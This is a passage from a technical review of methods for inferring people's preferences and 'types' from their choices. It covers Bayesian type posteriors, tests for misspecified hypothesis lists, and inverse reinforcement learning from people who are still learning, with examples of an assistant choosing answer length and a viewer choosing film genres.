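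The condition is stricter than it sounds because it also covers events defined over an endless series of choices. Any particular run of 100 picks has some probability under THOROUGH, so no such run can rule that type out. But the event "in the long run she picks the longer answer 60% of the time" is certain for our user and has probability zero under both THOROUGH and BRIEF. The observer therefore fails the condition even though it never sees a choice it considered impossible.

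An observer can meet the condition by giving the true type any positive prior probability, however small. A small prior only delays the learning. If the true type picks the longer answer 60% of the time and starts out a million times less probable than THOROUGH, the observer needs about 130 comparisons on average before the two are equally probable.

Including the true type is much harder when the other party is also learning. In papers of 1997 and 2005, Nachbar showed that in certain games, and under certain conditions on beliefs, players can't both predict each other correctly and play optimally given what they believe. Suppose two players repeatedly choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match and the second if they differ. The first player's list contains every simple pattern that the second might follow. The second player's best plan is to work out what the first will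 choose next and do the opposite. That plan contains a copy of the first player's learning procedure, so it is more complicated than any pattern on the list. Adding it to the list changes the first player's procedure, which changes the second player's best plan again.

A user and her assistant mostly want the same thing, so she has less reason to outguess it, but she may still adapt to it. For example, if she has learned that the assistant pads its replies, she may ask for "a very short answer" to offset the padding. Her request then reflects the assistant's habits as well as her own preference.

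### Types as programs

THOROUGH and BRIEF do not depend on anything that happened before the current choice. Albrecht and colleagues allow a type to be any program that reads the whole history of an interaction and returns a probability for each possible next action, so a type can represent someone who learns, holds a grudge or copies what the other party just did. The economist John Harsanyi introduced types in 1967 to describe games in which players have private information. Experts can write the types by hand, or a computer can generate them from past data or a description of the task.

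The observer's algorithm updates its probabilities over the types after each action. It then predicts how each type would respond to its possible next actions and picks the one with the highest expected payoff. Because it plans ahead and accounts for what it would learn along the way, it sometimes takes an action partly for the information.

Bayes' rule in its usual form multiplies the probabilities of the observed actions. Albrecht and colleagues call the result the *product posterior*. They extend Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to interactions where the situation changes from step to step. If the person has a single fixed type, and that type is on the list with a positive prior, the observer's predictions eventually become correct.

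The observer may predict a user's choices correctly and still not know her type. Suppose there are two kinds of user, and both stay with an assistant as long as its answers are good. After a bad answer, one kind leaves permanently with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. If a user leaves after the first bad answer, the odds that she is the second kind rise from even to 5 to 1. The observer then correctly predicts that she will never return, but the odds stay at 5 to 1 because it gets no more evidence about which kind she is.

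### People whose type changes at every step

The product posterior can fail if the person's type changes at random at every step. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of one type that always chooses A and another that always chooses B, with a coin flip deciding which applies each time. Once the person has chosen both A and B, neither type can explain all the choices, so both get probability zero and the posterior is undefined.

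If our user's questions arrive in random order, she resembles this case, since she behaves like THOROUGH on about two thirds of them and like BRIEF on the rest. Every choice has a nonzero probability under both THOROUGH and BRIEF, so Bayes' rule gives odds of a trillion to one without visibly breaking down.

The *sum posterior* adds the probabilities of the observed actions, whereas the product posterior multiplies them. For our user, THOROUGH's total is 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.2 = 56 and BRIEF's is 44, so the observer treats her as 56% THOROUGH and 44% BRIEF. That is much closer to the real split of 66 and 34, but still wrong. The rule also works poorly for a user who really is THOROUGH. If she picks 80 longer answers out of 100, the sum posterior gives her type a probability of 68%, and more data won't raise it.

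Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior finds the right proportions if the types' *overlap* and *stochasticity* both shrink to zero over time. Overlap is high when several types could have produced the same action, and stochasticity is how randomly each type acts. They argue that designers should avoid overlapping types anyway, and that many learning programs act less randomly as they gain experience. Neither argument helps much with people choosing between answers, because their choices remain noisy. Fitting the proportions directly, as expectation-maximisation does, works better for THOROUGH and BRIEF. A mixture of two thirds THOROUGH and one third BRIEF predicts 60 longer picks out of 100.

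The *correlated posterior* handles several people whose types depend on each other. Suppose two overseers are reviewing answers, and whenever one judges like type A, the other judges like type B. Each is type A half the time, so the sum posterior, which treats them separately, gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25%. The correlated posterior multiplies the two overseers' probabilities within each step before adding up the steps, so it correctly gives zero probability to both having the same type. It stores a probability for every combination, so five overseers with ten possible types each require 100,000 numbers instead of 50.

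All three posteriors are calculated on the assumption that every real type is on the list, and none of them identifies what makes our user change. Even with the right proportions, the assistant would still have to guess whether its next answer should be long. People who keep one type for a while and then switch are a separate problem.

### Priors that matter after the type is known

With enough evidence, Bayes' rule usually overrides the prior. Albrecht and colleagues tested whether this makes it safe to start with equal probabilities by simulating 78 simple two-player games and comparing ten ways of setting the prior. The observer always had ten types on its list, one of which was correct. It often identified the correct type within three to five rounds and usually within 20, but the prior still affected its long-run payoffs, often significantly.

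The effect came from the early rounds. Different priors led to different opening moves, and the other player adapted to those moves, which changed the rest of the game. The same could happen with an assistant. If its prior leads it to give short answers at first, a user may get into the habit of asking narrow questions and keep doing so after the assistant has worked out that she likes detail.

The observer consistently earned more when its prior favoured types it could earn a lot against. When the prior favoured types likely to do well themselves, the other player earned more and the outcome was fairer. Planning further ahead sometimes weakened the prior's effect, because the observer could see how to recover from a bad start. In other cases it strengthened the effect, because differences between the types became visible only several moves ahead.

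### Completing a task with the wrong types

An observer can succeed even if every type on its list is wrong. In one example from Albrecht and colleagues, the other player alternates left, right, left, right. The observer's list contains one type that always goes right and another that repeats left, right, right. Each type is wrong about half the time. But if the task is to match the other player's move once, the observer succeeds by the second move, because both types correctly predict "right" for that move.

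Now suppose the list contains only a type that alternates in the opposite order: right, left, right, left. The observer makes the wrong move every time, expecting to succeed. Albrecht and colleagues call such a list *critical*, meaning that the observer can get stuck in a loop where it believes it is completing the task, when a different action would complete it. Including a type that learns the other player's pattern from experience prevents this, because that type eventually predicts better than the fixed types.

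They also give conditions for stronger guarantees, by comparing the observer with an ideal one that always knows the true types. The observer has the same chance of eventually finishing as the ideal one if the list isn't critical, the observer only takes actions that the ideal one might also take, and it doesn't prefer faster finishes. It has the same chance of finishing within any given time if there is a *probabilistic bisimulation* between the two, which means we can sort the possible situations into groups so that both observers move from group to group with the same probabilities. Efficient algorithms can check for a bisimulation, but someone has to supply the true types first. The check is useful for testing a design against simulated people, but an assistant can't use it to find out whether its list covers the user it is talking to.

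### Testing a type during the interaction

To tell whether its list of types includes the person, the assistant needs a test that uses only the person's actions. One such test is a *predictive check*, in which the assistant uses a type to simulate choices and compares some feature of them with the person's real choices. If the real choices look very unusual next to the simulated ones, the assistant should doubt the type. The posterior can't provide this test because it compares types only with each other.

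Albrecht and colleagues built a version for interactions, where each action may depend on everything before it. Standard tests assume independent, identically distributed data, and that assumption fails here. At each step of the real history, their algorithm samples an action the type might have taken. It scores the real and simulated actions, estimates how much the difference in scores varies by chance, and rejects the type if the real difference is too extreme. The observer can test a single type this way, or test its beliefs as a whole by averaging all its types, weighted by their current probabilities.

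One of their scores divides the probability of the chosen action under a type by the probability of that type's most likely action. Under THOROUGH, picking the longer option scores 1 and picking the shorter one scores 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A real THOROUGH user averages 0.85, while our user averages 0.70. For a THOROUGH user, the standard deviation of the average over 100 comparisons is 0.03, so our user's average is five standard deviations too low.

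In simulations, half the observers had the correct hypothesis and half had a wrong one. When the other player's action probabilities followed a random sequence, the test's accuracy was often close to 100% over 10,000 steps, even with 20 possible actions. One score did badly when used alone because it compared only the overall frequency of each action, which was nearly the same for all the random players.

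That failure matters for our user because a total can hide a mistake about individual choices. Suppose 80 of another user's 100 questions are about medicine, and she always picks the longer answer to those and the shorter answer to the rest. She picks 80 longer answers, as THOROUGH predicts, so testing the total would not reveal the error. Counting her picks by subject would.

The test worked less well on players that adapted to the observer. It usually accepted correct hypotheses but failed to reject many wrong ones, because its only data were the other player's responses to the observer's own actions. It could not detect a hypothesis that was wrong only about situations that never came up. When the observer acted at random, the test caught many more errors. An assistant that has settled on THOROUGH and shows only long answers has the same problem, and would have to offer a short answer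 occasionally to find out if it is wrong.

The algorithm rejects a type when its p-value falls below 0.01. Albrecht and colleagues calculate this p-value by dividing the height of a fitted curve at the observed value by the height of its peak, whereas the standard method measures the area in the tail. For a normal curve, their threshold corresponds to just over three standard deviations, which a correct type would exceed about 0.24% of the time in a single test. Repeating the test after every action makes false alarms more likely.

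### What a few comparisons can show

A new user has made only a few choices, which limits any test, however good the score. The next table assumes that someone picks the longer answer 60% of the time, and that the observer rejects THOROUGH when the number of times they do so falls in the lowest 1% of the distribution THOROUGH predicts.

| Comparisons | Longer picks | Odds on THOROUGH over BRIEF | Chance of this few or fewer from a THOROUGH user | Chance that the test rejects THOROUGH |
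|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 16 to 1 | 12% | 17% |
| 20 | 12 | 256 to 1 | 3.2% | 40% |
| 50 | 30 | 1 million to 1 | 0.09% | 76% |
| 100 | 60 | 1.1 trillion to 1 | Under 0.001% | 98% |

After 100 comparisons, the result is five standard deviations below what the THOROUGH type predicts, and the observer should discard the type. After ten, about one THOROUGH user in eight would pick six or fewer longer answers. BRIEF users pick six or more only 0.6% of the time, so a test on the same ten comparisons rejects BRIEF, while THOROUGH still appears to fit.

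A more specific check can work sooner. Suppose three of our user's first ten questions aren't about medicine. She has about an even chance of picking the shorter answer all three times, while a THOROUGH user would do so only 0.8% of the time. But the observer has to decide to check the subject before seeing the choices. If it keeps adding checks, such as the time of day, the device and the wording of the question, one will eventually fail by chance. With 20 independent checks at the 1% level, a user who really is THOROUGH fails at least one about 18% of the time.

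### Enlarging the list

An observer who rejects the list still has no replacement for it. Albrecht and colleagues suggest trying other types or falling back on a cautious default plan. A designer can also build some flexibility into the list from the start, and different ways of doing this lead to different interpretations of the same choices.

| Change to the list | After 6 longer picks of 10 | After 60 of 100 |
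|---|---|---|
| No change | THOROUGH leads 16 to 1 | THOROUGH leads 1.1 trillion to 1 |
| A type with an adjustable rate of longer picks | Rate 60%, standard error 15 points | Rate 60%, standard error 5 points |
| A none-of-these type with prior probability 10% | 18% likely | 99.9% likely |
| A growing list, after 50 users of each type | New type 2% likely | New type 99% likely |
| Types that fix only which length is better | "Longer" leads 1.2 to 1 | "Longer" leads 7.5 to 1 |

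**Adjustable parameters.** A designer could list a separate type for every rate of longer picks, but each one would need its own storage and computation. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, instead let each type contain adjustable numbers, and estimate those numbers along with the probability of the type. To save time, their method updates the numbers for only some types after each action, such as those that currently look likely or those whose estimates have recently changed the most. In a simulated game where agents with different skill levels have to cooperate to collect items, updating one type per step was enough to complete substantially more tasks than using random estimates.

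The method still assumes that the list includes the person's true type, with some setting of its numbers. For our user, a single rate of 60% matches the total but is wrong for medicine, where her rate is 80%, and for everything else, where it is 20%.

A **none-of-these type** gives the observer somewhere to put its probability when nothing else fits. In the table, it treats every rate of longer picks from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Because it covers such a wide range, it does poorly when a specific type is right. For a user who picks 80 longer answers out of 100, THOROUGH beats it by about 45 to 1. It is also still well behind for our user after ten comparisons. Once the none-of-these type becomes the most probable, the assistant knows not to rely on THOROUGH or BRIEF but still doesn't know what she wants.

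**A growing number of types.** An observer with many users can add a type when someone fits none of the existing ones. In a common version, the Dirichlet process, each new user belongs to an existing type with probability proportional to the number of people already in it, and to a new type with probability proportional to a constant. With a constant of 1, and 50 earlier users each in THOROUGH and BRIEF, our user starts with a 1 in 101 chance of being a new type. Her 100 comparisons raise that to 99%. The observer can then recognise the next person like her more quickly, which a none-of-these type doesn't allow. But the new type contains only what the model measures, so if the model leaves out the subject, the observer will record her as someone who likes long answers 60% of the time.

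Two people can agree about which option is best and still differ in how strongly they feel or how they use a rating scale. *Latent Preference Bandits* (Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson, 2025) therefore defines a type only by its order of the options from best to worst, and allows any set of rewards that fits that order.

For each type, the method finds the admissible rewards that best fit the person's ratings. Suppose a user has rated eight long answers and eight short ones, with averages of 3 and 4. A type that ranks short answers first can match both averages. A type that ranks long answers first can't give short answers the higher reward, so its best fit is 3.5 for both. If individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1, the ratings are about 7.4 (e²) times as likely under the first type. The method then picks a type at random, with probability proportional to how well it fits, gives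 the user the option that type ranks first, and updates on the new rating.

Mwai and colleagues tested this in simulations with five types and ten options, and on a task built from film ratings. When people of the same type used the rating scale the same way, the method did about as well as one that knew each type's exact average rewards, though it learned somewhat more slowly in the simulations. When their scales differed, it did better, because the exact rewards were wrong for many people. The film experiment used artificial rating scales, so it doesn't show how much real people's scales differ.

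If each type specifies only the order of our user's preferences, the observer is much less prone to false certainty about her. A type that prefers longer answers can exactly fit her 60 picks out of 100 comparisons, while a type that prefers shorter answers can get no closer than indifference. The odds between them are then 7.5 to 1 instead of a trillion to one. The observer still has to list the possible orders, and ten options already have millions. Each order of the two lengths is also wrong for her on some subjects.

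### Measuring whether any hypothesis explains the feedback

A low estimate of the rationality parameter β can also be a sign that the person's values may not be among the observer's hypotheses. If the observer estimates β along with the values, and no hypothesis explains the choices well, β comes out low for all of them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this to help a robot detect that someone cares about a feature it doesn't know. Since choices determine only the product of β and the weights, the paper fixes the norm of the weight vector at 1 so that β is comparable across hypotheses.

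For our user, the best-fitting β under THOROUGH's values is ln(0.6/0.4) / ln 4 = 0.29, compared with 1 for an ordinary THOROUGH user. After 100 comparisons the standard error is 0.15, so her β is clearly below 1. After ten it is 0.47, and a β of 1 is still plausible. Even with plenty of data, a low β could mean either that her type is missing from the list or that she is a careless THOROUGH user. To distinguish these, the observer can look for a feature that brings β back up. If the observer adds a type that wants long answers about medicine and short ones elsewhere, 80 of her 100 picks match that type's preferences, and β returns to 1. The odds for that type over THOROUGH are 4²⁰ to one, or about a trillion to one, the same as the odds for THOROUGH over BRIEF.

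Bobu and colleagues tested their method on 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The robot's model included three things a person might care about: efficient movement, staying close to the table and staying away from a laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, the correct hypothesis had a high β in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a preference the model left out, β was low for every hypothesis.

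The method failed when the missing feature was correlated with a known one. From a different starting position, some people who were keeping the cup away from their own bodies also kept it well away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. Other people moved the cup along a path near the laptop, so combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence again. The same problem arises with the student who kept a long answer for its worked example, if the longer answers are the ones that contain examples.

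Bobu and colleagues also adapted the method to physical corrections, where the robot has to respond at once. The robot compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. For example, someone who wants the cup closer to the table pushes straight down, while someone who wants it upright twists it and changes its height only by accident. The robot uses this comparison to estimate the probability that its features explain the push, and it learns less from the push when that probability is lower. If its features almost certainly don't explain the push, the robot leaves its estimate of what the person wants nearly unchanged, much as it would if its list included a none-of-these type.

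In a study with 12 other participants, the robot that did this ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than a standard learner when people corrected something outside its model. The two did not differ significantly when people corrected a feature the model included. The robot did better because it avoided learning the wrong thing from a correction, but it still couldn't learn to keep the cup upright without a feature for the cup's angle.

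These experiments used only a few features. Bobu and colleagues expect missing features to be harder to detect in richer models, because a flexible model can usually find some hypothesis that fits a single piece of feedback. The mismatch becomes visible only when no hypothesis fits all the feedback. That takes much more feedback than a new user provides.

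## Inferring the values of someone who is still learning

A new subscriber to a film service watches two thrillers, two comedies, two romances and two documentaries, then only thrillers. She would have enjoyed thrillers most from the start, but she had to try the other genres to learn this. An observer that applies the logit rule to her first eight films infers that she has no favourite genre. After 20 films, it still expects her to pick something other than a thriller 30% of the time, although her last 12 were all thrillers.

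Most of the methods so far assume that the chooser already knows how much she will like each option. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) work out what an observer can infer when her values are fixed but she is still finding out which options serve them. Their results are purely theoretical and depend heavily on how she learns and what the observer needs to know.

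### Two models of a learner

The observer sees each choice but not how much the chooser enjoyed it, and after every choice it makes a new estimate of her reward function. Her *regret* after T choices is the reward she missed by not taking the best option every time:

regret = T × r(best option) − [r(choice 1) + r(choice 2) + … + r(choice T)]

A *no-regret learner* keeps her total regret below some bound f(T) that grows more slowly than T, so her average regret per choice shrinks to zero. Suppose our viewer values thrillers at 1, comedies at 0.6, romances at 0.4 and documentaries at 0.2. Her total regret from the six films that weren't thrillers is 2 × (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8) = 3.6, which averages 0.18 per film after 20 films and 0.036 after 100.

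A *converging logit learner* applies the logit rule to her current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true ones. More exactly, her largest error for any option at each step, summed over T steps, stays below a bound f(T) that grows more slowly than T. With a fixed β, she still picks documentaries occasionally after she has learned everything. Her regret therefore keeps growing in proportion to T, so the two models describe different people.

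Abdel Sadek and colleagues use three measures of the observer's error, each added up over all its estimates.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Best-response distance | The reward lost by taking the option that the estimate ranks first |
| KL distance | The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the logit choice probabilities under the estimated and the true rewards |
| Norm | The error in the rewards themselves, such as the largest error for any option |

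An estimate that ranks thrillers first has a best-response distance of zero, even if it gets every other genre wrong.

### What a no-regret learner reveals

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer can keep its best-response distance within 1 + f(T) by always predicting that the chooser's last choice is her best option. Its recommendations repeat her choices one step late, so over T steps it loses at most 1 for its blind first guess, plus what she lost on her first T − 1 choices, which is at most f(T). If it first guesses documentaries for our viewer, it loses 0.8 + 3.6 = 4.4. For sequences of choices, such as routes, the observer applies the same rule separately in each state. It needs one blind guess per state, so the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

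An assistant that followed this rule wouldn't help the viewer much, because it would repeat each of her mistakes one film later. Counting her choices is more informative. If she has watched 94 thrillers out of 100 films and her regret is at most 3.6, thrillers are at most 3.6/94 ≈ 0.04 worse than her best genre. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a similar argument to show that the observer can make a single prediction at the end, though this multiplies the bound by the number of options.

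The observer can't guarantee learning much beyond which option is best. Suppose the viewer watches a thriller every time. She has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and the other three genres 0, and she also has none if all four genres are worth 0.25. Her choices are the same in both cases, so the observer's estimates are too. The two reward functions are √(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) = 0.87 apart. At every step, the observer's distances from the two must add up to at least 0.87, so the total error over T steps is at least 0.43 × T for at least one of them. More data doesn't help, because the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps. The same example rules out good guarantees for the KL distance and for the largest error.

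The obvious weakness of this proof is that the viewer never learns anything. A real learner doesn't know in advance that thrillers are best. She has to try other genres in case they are better, and her experiments might reveal how much she likes them. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows that this depends on how she experiments. Suppose she picks her first 100 films out of 1,000 at random and then commits to the genre with the best average. She has low regret whatever the rewards are, but her first 100 picks don't depend on what she enjoys, so her choices still reveal only which genre had the best average.

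The observer can do much better if it knows her exact method and that method depends on what she enjoys. A standard example is the *upper confidence bound* rule, which picks the option with the highest total of average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. In one version the bonus is √(2 ln T / n), where T is the total number of choices she plans to make and n is the number of times she has tried the option. Suppose she plans to watch 1,000 films, has seen 900 thrillers and 40 comedies, and now goes back to comedies. The two totals must be about equal when she switches. The bonuses are 0.12 for thrillers and 0.59 for comedies, so her average enjoyment must be about 0.46 higher for thrillers than for comedies.

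Guo and colleagues give estimators for this rule and for one that eliminates options as they fall behind, and prove that both achieve the best possible rate. They also prove that for any learner who tries an option n times on average, no observer can guarantee an average error below 1/(16√n) in estimating that option's reward. An efficient learner tries inferior options only about log T times, so the better she learns, the less she reveals about them. Going from 100 films to 10,000 doubles log T but lowers the limit on error by only 29%. These methods suit software that runs a known algorithm, such as the automated search for battery-charging settings in the paper's experiments, better than they suit people, whose algorithms we rarely know.

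Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, don't require the observer to know the learner's exact algorithm, but they infer her current beliefs about the rewards rather than the true rewards. They assume that she picks each option about as often as she thinks it likely to be the best, and that the observer can estimate her choice probabilities at each step. The observer also has to know how uncertain she was at the start and how much her enjoyment varies, so that it can calculate her current uncertainty from how often she has tried each option.

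Suppose there are only two genres, and her uncertainty is 0.2 for thrillers and 0.4 for comedies. Under one version of their model, if she picks thrillers 80% of the time, she believes they are 0.50 better. Misjudging the 80% as 79% changes the observer's estimate by only 0.02, but misjudging 99% as 98% changes it by 0.16. The method therefore works best while she is still exploring, and Petriconi and colleagues measure its error only on the rounds when she is. The observer also picks up her mistaken beliefs. If the comedies she tried happened to be bad ones, it will underrate comedies too.

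### Averaging the choices of a converging logit learner

A converging logit learner never stops picking every option, which lets the observer recover her whole reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an *averaging estimator*, which finds the rewards for which the logit rule would reproduce the shares of her past choices:

estimated r(c) = (1/β) × [ln(share of c) − average of ln(share) over all options]

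This fixes the average reward at zero, since choices can't determine it. Suppose a viewer with β = 1 has watched 20 films from three genres. The last two columns show the estimated rewards and the rewards she will settle on. Once she has settled on those rewards, she would pick the genres 75%, 20% and 5% of the time.

| Genre | First 10 films | Last 10 films | Share of all 20 | Estimated reward | True reward |
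|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrillers | 4 | 8 | 60% | 0.75 | 1.34 |
| Comedies | 3 | 2 | 25% | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| Documentaries | 3 | 0 | 15% | −0.63 | −1.36 |

The estimated rewards are in the right order but too close together, because her early sampling counts as much as her later choices. Using only the last ten films would give documentaries an estimated reward of minus infinity, the logarithm of zero, because she watched none in that period.

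With probability at least 1 − ε, the largest error at each step t up to T is below

(2 / (β × κ)) × √(2 ln(2K(T − 1)/ε) / (t − 1)) + (1/κ) × f(t − 1)/(t − 1)

where K is the number of options. The first term covers chance variation in her choices, and the second covers her own mistakes about what she likes. Both shrink as choices accumulate. If f grows like √T and κ doesn't approach zero, the total error grows only slightly faster than √T, so the average error per step goes to zero.

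The bound depends on rare options through κ, the smallest share or true choice probability of any option. The estimator uses logarithms, which change quickly near zero. Raising the share of thrillers from 50% to 51% changes its logarithm by 0.02, while raising the share of documentaries from 1% to 2% changes its logarithm by 0.69. A few accidental picks of a rare option can therefore change its estimated reward a lot.

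In the example, κ is 0.05. With ε = 0.05, the first term of the bound is about 35 after 20 films, although the actual error is only 0.73. Getting that term below 0.5 would take about 219,000 films. The guarantee also applies only after she has tried every option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may stop being useful when there are very many options.

| Measure of error | No-regret learner | Converging logit learner |
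|---|---|---|
| Best-response distance | At most 1 + f(T) | Conjecture |
| KL distance | No good guarantee possible | Conjecture |
| Largest reward error | No good guarantee possible | Proven for the averaging estimator |

The conjecture is that some method keeps the total KL distance within a constant multiple of β√(KT), with a similar bound for sequences of choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a small KL distance implies a small best-response distance. The averaging result already gives a weak version of both. For example, if every estimated reward is within 0.1 of the truth, the option that looks best can be at most 0.2 worse than the real best. There is still no proof of a guarantee that covers the early steps and doesn't weaken when some options are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also leave open whether their results hold when the same option, such as a film, is more enjoyable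 on some days than on others.

### Learners who reveal more than experts

In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020), the observer sees each choice and its outcome, but not how much the chooser likes that outcome. Seeing outcomes can allow the observer to infer more about the preferences of someone who is still learning than about those of someone who knows the options well.

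Their simplest example has two buttons, one that usually gives an apple and one that usually gives a banana, but the machine sometimes swaps the fruit. The observer wants to know which fruit the person prefers. An expert who knows the odds presses the button for her favourite. As swaps become more common, she has less reason to care which button she presses, so her choice reveals less. A learner doesn't know the odds, so her first press reveals nothing. Her second press responds to the fruit she got, and it is equally informative however often the machine swaps.

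Suppose an expert with a perfect machine presses the right button 80% of the time. Suppose also that a learner repeats her first press 80% of the time if she liked the fruit and 20% of the time if she didn't. Two presses then give the following information gain about which fruit each of them prefers.

| Chance of a swap | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.46 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 25% | 0.15 bits | 0.28 bits |
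| 50% | 0 bits | 0.28 bits |

Giles and Chan also show that a learner's choices can reveal differences that potential shaping hides in settled behaviour. In the café street example, one reward function valued the near café at 2, and the other valued it at −3 with a bonus of 5 for standing in its doorway. A settled walker behaves identically under both. Suppose instead that the walker is new to the street, expects 0 from anything untried, and goes into the near café on the first morning. At the door the next morning, with β = 1, the walker compares that experience with an expected 0 for walking on. The probability of going in again is 88% under the first reward function and 5% under the second, so a single repeat visit favours the first by almost 19 to 1.

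The inference resolves the ambiguity about rewards only by assuming what the walker expected at the start. A pessimistic newcomer who expected −5 from anything untried would also return with probability 88% under the second reward function.

In a larger simulation, the observer had to infer the rewards of two squares on a 5 × 5 grid. There were 25 possibilities, so the true rewards started with a probability of 4%. After 181 demonstrations, an observer that mistook a learner for an expert still gave the true rewards a probability of barely more than 4%. Mistaking an expert for a learner was about as bad. An observer that knew it was watching a learner did much better, even with one parameter of the learning rule wrong. When the true value of that parameter was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an observer that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true rewards a probability of at least 20%.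 Giles and Chan did not test human learners. In this simulation, experts who made few mistakes were more informative than learners.

### Helping while watching

An assistant can also influence what the person learns. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), a person asks for one of several options in each round, and a robot sees the request and decides which option to provide. The person then experiences the result, but the robot never sees how much they liked it.

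Helping someone who already knows their preferences is easy in this setting. If they request the best option more often than any other, the robot can always provide the option they have requested most so far. On average, it will then make only a limited number of mistakes in total, however long it continues.

The same policy can fail permanently with a learner. Suppose a viewer always asks for the genre with the best average so far, and her first thriller is bad. She asks for comedies, the assistant plays comedies, and she never sees another thriller. Chan and colleagues prove that the assistant can prevent this by occasionally providing every option, less and less often but without ever stopping. In the remaining rounds, it provides the most requested option. If the person asks for the option with the best average more often than any other, the share of wrong choices goes to zero.

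A poor learner can be easier to help than a good one. Someone who follows *win-stay-lose-shift* asks a robot for the same option again after a success and a different one, chosen at random, after a failure. Without help, she never settles on the best option. But the robot can infer from each request exactly whether the last round was a success, so it can do the learning for her. Over 50 rounds with four options, her average regret was 3.5 with the robot's help, compared with 3.2 for the best unaided learner.

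This requires the robot to know how the person learns. The next table shows how much the robot's help raised or lowered simulated people's total reward, depending on what the robot assumed.

| How the person learns | Robot assumes the right rule | Robot assumes "best average so far, with slips" | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with slips | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
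| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (picks options as often as they seem likely to be best) | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (adds a bonus for uncertainty) | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (a near-optimal rule) | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

A robot that ignored the person's learning was worse than no help in four of the five cases. Assuming the "best average so far" rule helped every learner except the near-optimal one, so an imperfect model of learning can still be useful. But people who followed that rule gained only when the robot assumed exactly that rule. Assuming a different learning rule left them worse off by between 0.11 and 2.20. This is less encouraging than Giles and Chan's result, probably because Giles and Chan varied one parameter within a family of rules, while Chan and colleagues changed the rule itself.

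In a variant where the robot must either act or let the person act, the robot learned to first try different options so that the person could find out what they liked, then watch what they chose, and finally provide the option that seemed best. A film service could similarly show a new viewer a range of genres before drawing conclusions from her requests.

### Reading values from the direction of change

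Suppose a user picked the longer answer 20% of the time last month and 40% this month. An observer who assumes she already knows what suits her would conclude from either month that she prefers short answers. If she is still learning, the increase suggests that she is discovering that she prefers long ones.

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, infer rewards from such improvements. They assume that a learner first works out how good each action would be if she otherwise continued to behave as before, and then applies the logit rule to those values. If π₁ is her old policy and π₂ her new one, the reward is

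r(s, a) = (1/β) × [ln π₂(a | s) + γ × average divergence of π₁ from π₂ in the next state]

up to potential shaping. Two consecutive policies are enough if the observer knows them exactly, along with β, γ and where actions lead. In a small grid world, an agent trained on the recovered reward reached the best possible score of 5.68, although the learner had improved only from −19.7 to 0.72.

In a more realistic test, the observer saw 1,000 steps of behaviour after each update and assumed the wrong β. It outscored three of the four kinds of learner. With the fourth, a standard algorithm called Q-learning, the observer scored 3.65 and the learner 3.99, a difference well within the variation between runs.

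Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that people make mistakes and don't improve steadily. They assume instead that the learner adjusts her policy in the direction that increases her expected reward fastest. For a user choosing between two lengths, let p be her probability of picking the longer answer. Each adjustment then changes her log odds by

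step size × p × (1 − p) × reward difference

Her log odds rose from −1.39 to −0.41, and p(1 − p) was 0.16 at the start. If this was one adjustment, the step size times the reward difference is about 6.1. The longer answer is therefore better for her, but we can't tell how much better without knowing the step size, since a difference of 3 with a step size of 2 fits about as well as a difference of 1.5 with a step size of 4. Ramponi and colleagues can estimate how the step size varies over time, but doubling every step size and halving every reward would fit the behaviour equally well.

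*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also assumes this kind of update, with a small step size that the observer knows. The reward can be a neural network, whereas Ramponi and colleagues use a weighted sum of known features. To estimate a policy that keeps changing, the method groups neighbouring stretches of behaviour and treats each group as coming from a single policy. Larger groups reduce noise but mix policies that differ more, so the best group size depends on how fast the person learns.

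All three methods need enough data to show that her behaviour has changed. With ten choices in each month, a rise from 20% to 40% is one standard error and could easily be chance. With 100 choices in each month, the same rise is just over three standard errors.

### What a short record can support

The guarantees are most informative for long sequences of choices, but a new user has made only a few. For our viewer's first eight films, the bound of 1 + f(T) tells us little, because it allows a loss of 4.6 when even the worst possible recommendations would lose at most 8. Early choices are also the most affected by learning, since someone new to the options starts by trying them out.

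Chan and colleagues tested an observer that saw only five choices among four options. They scored it by the logarithm of the probability density it assigned to the true rewards. The prior scores 0, so a negative score means the observer would have done better to ignore the choices.

| How the person learns | Observer knows the rule | Observer assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with slips | 0.49 | −0.23 |
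| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |

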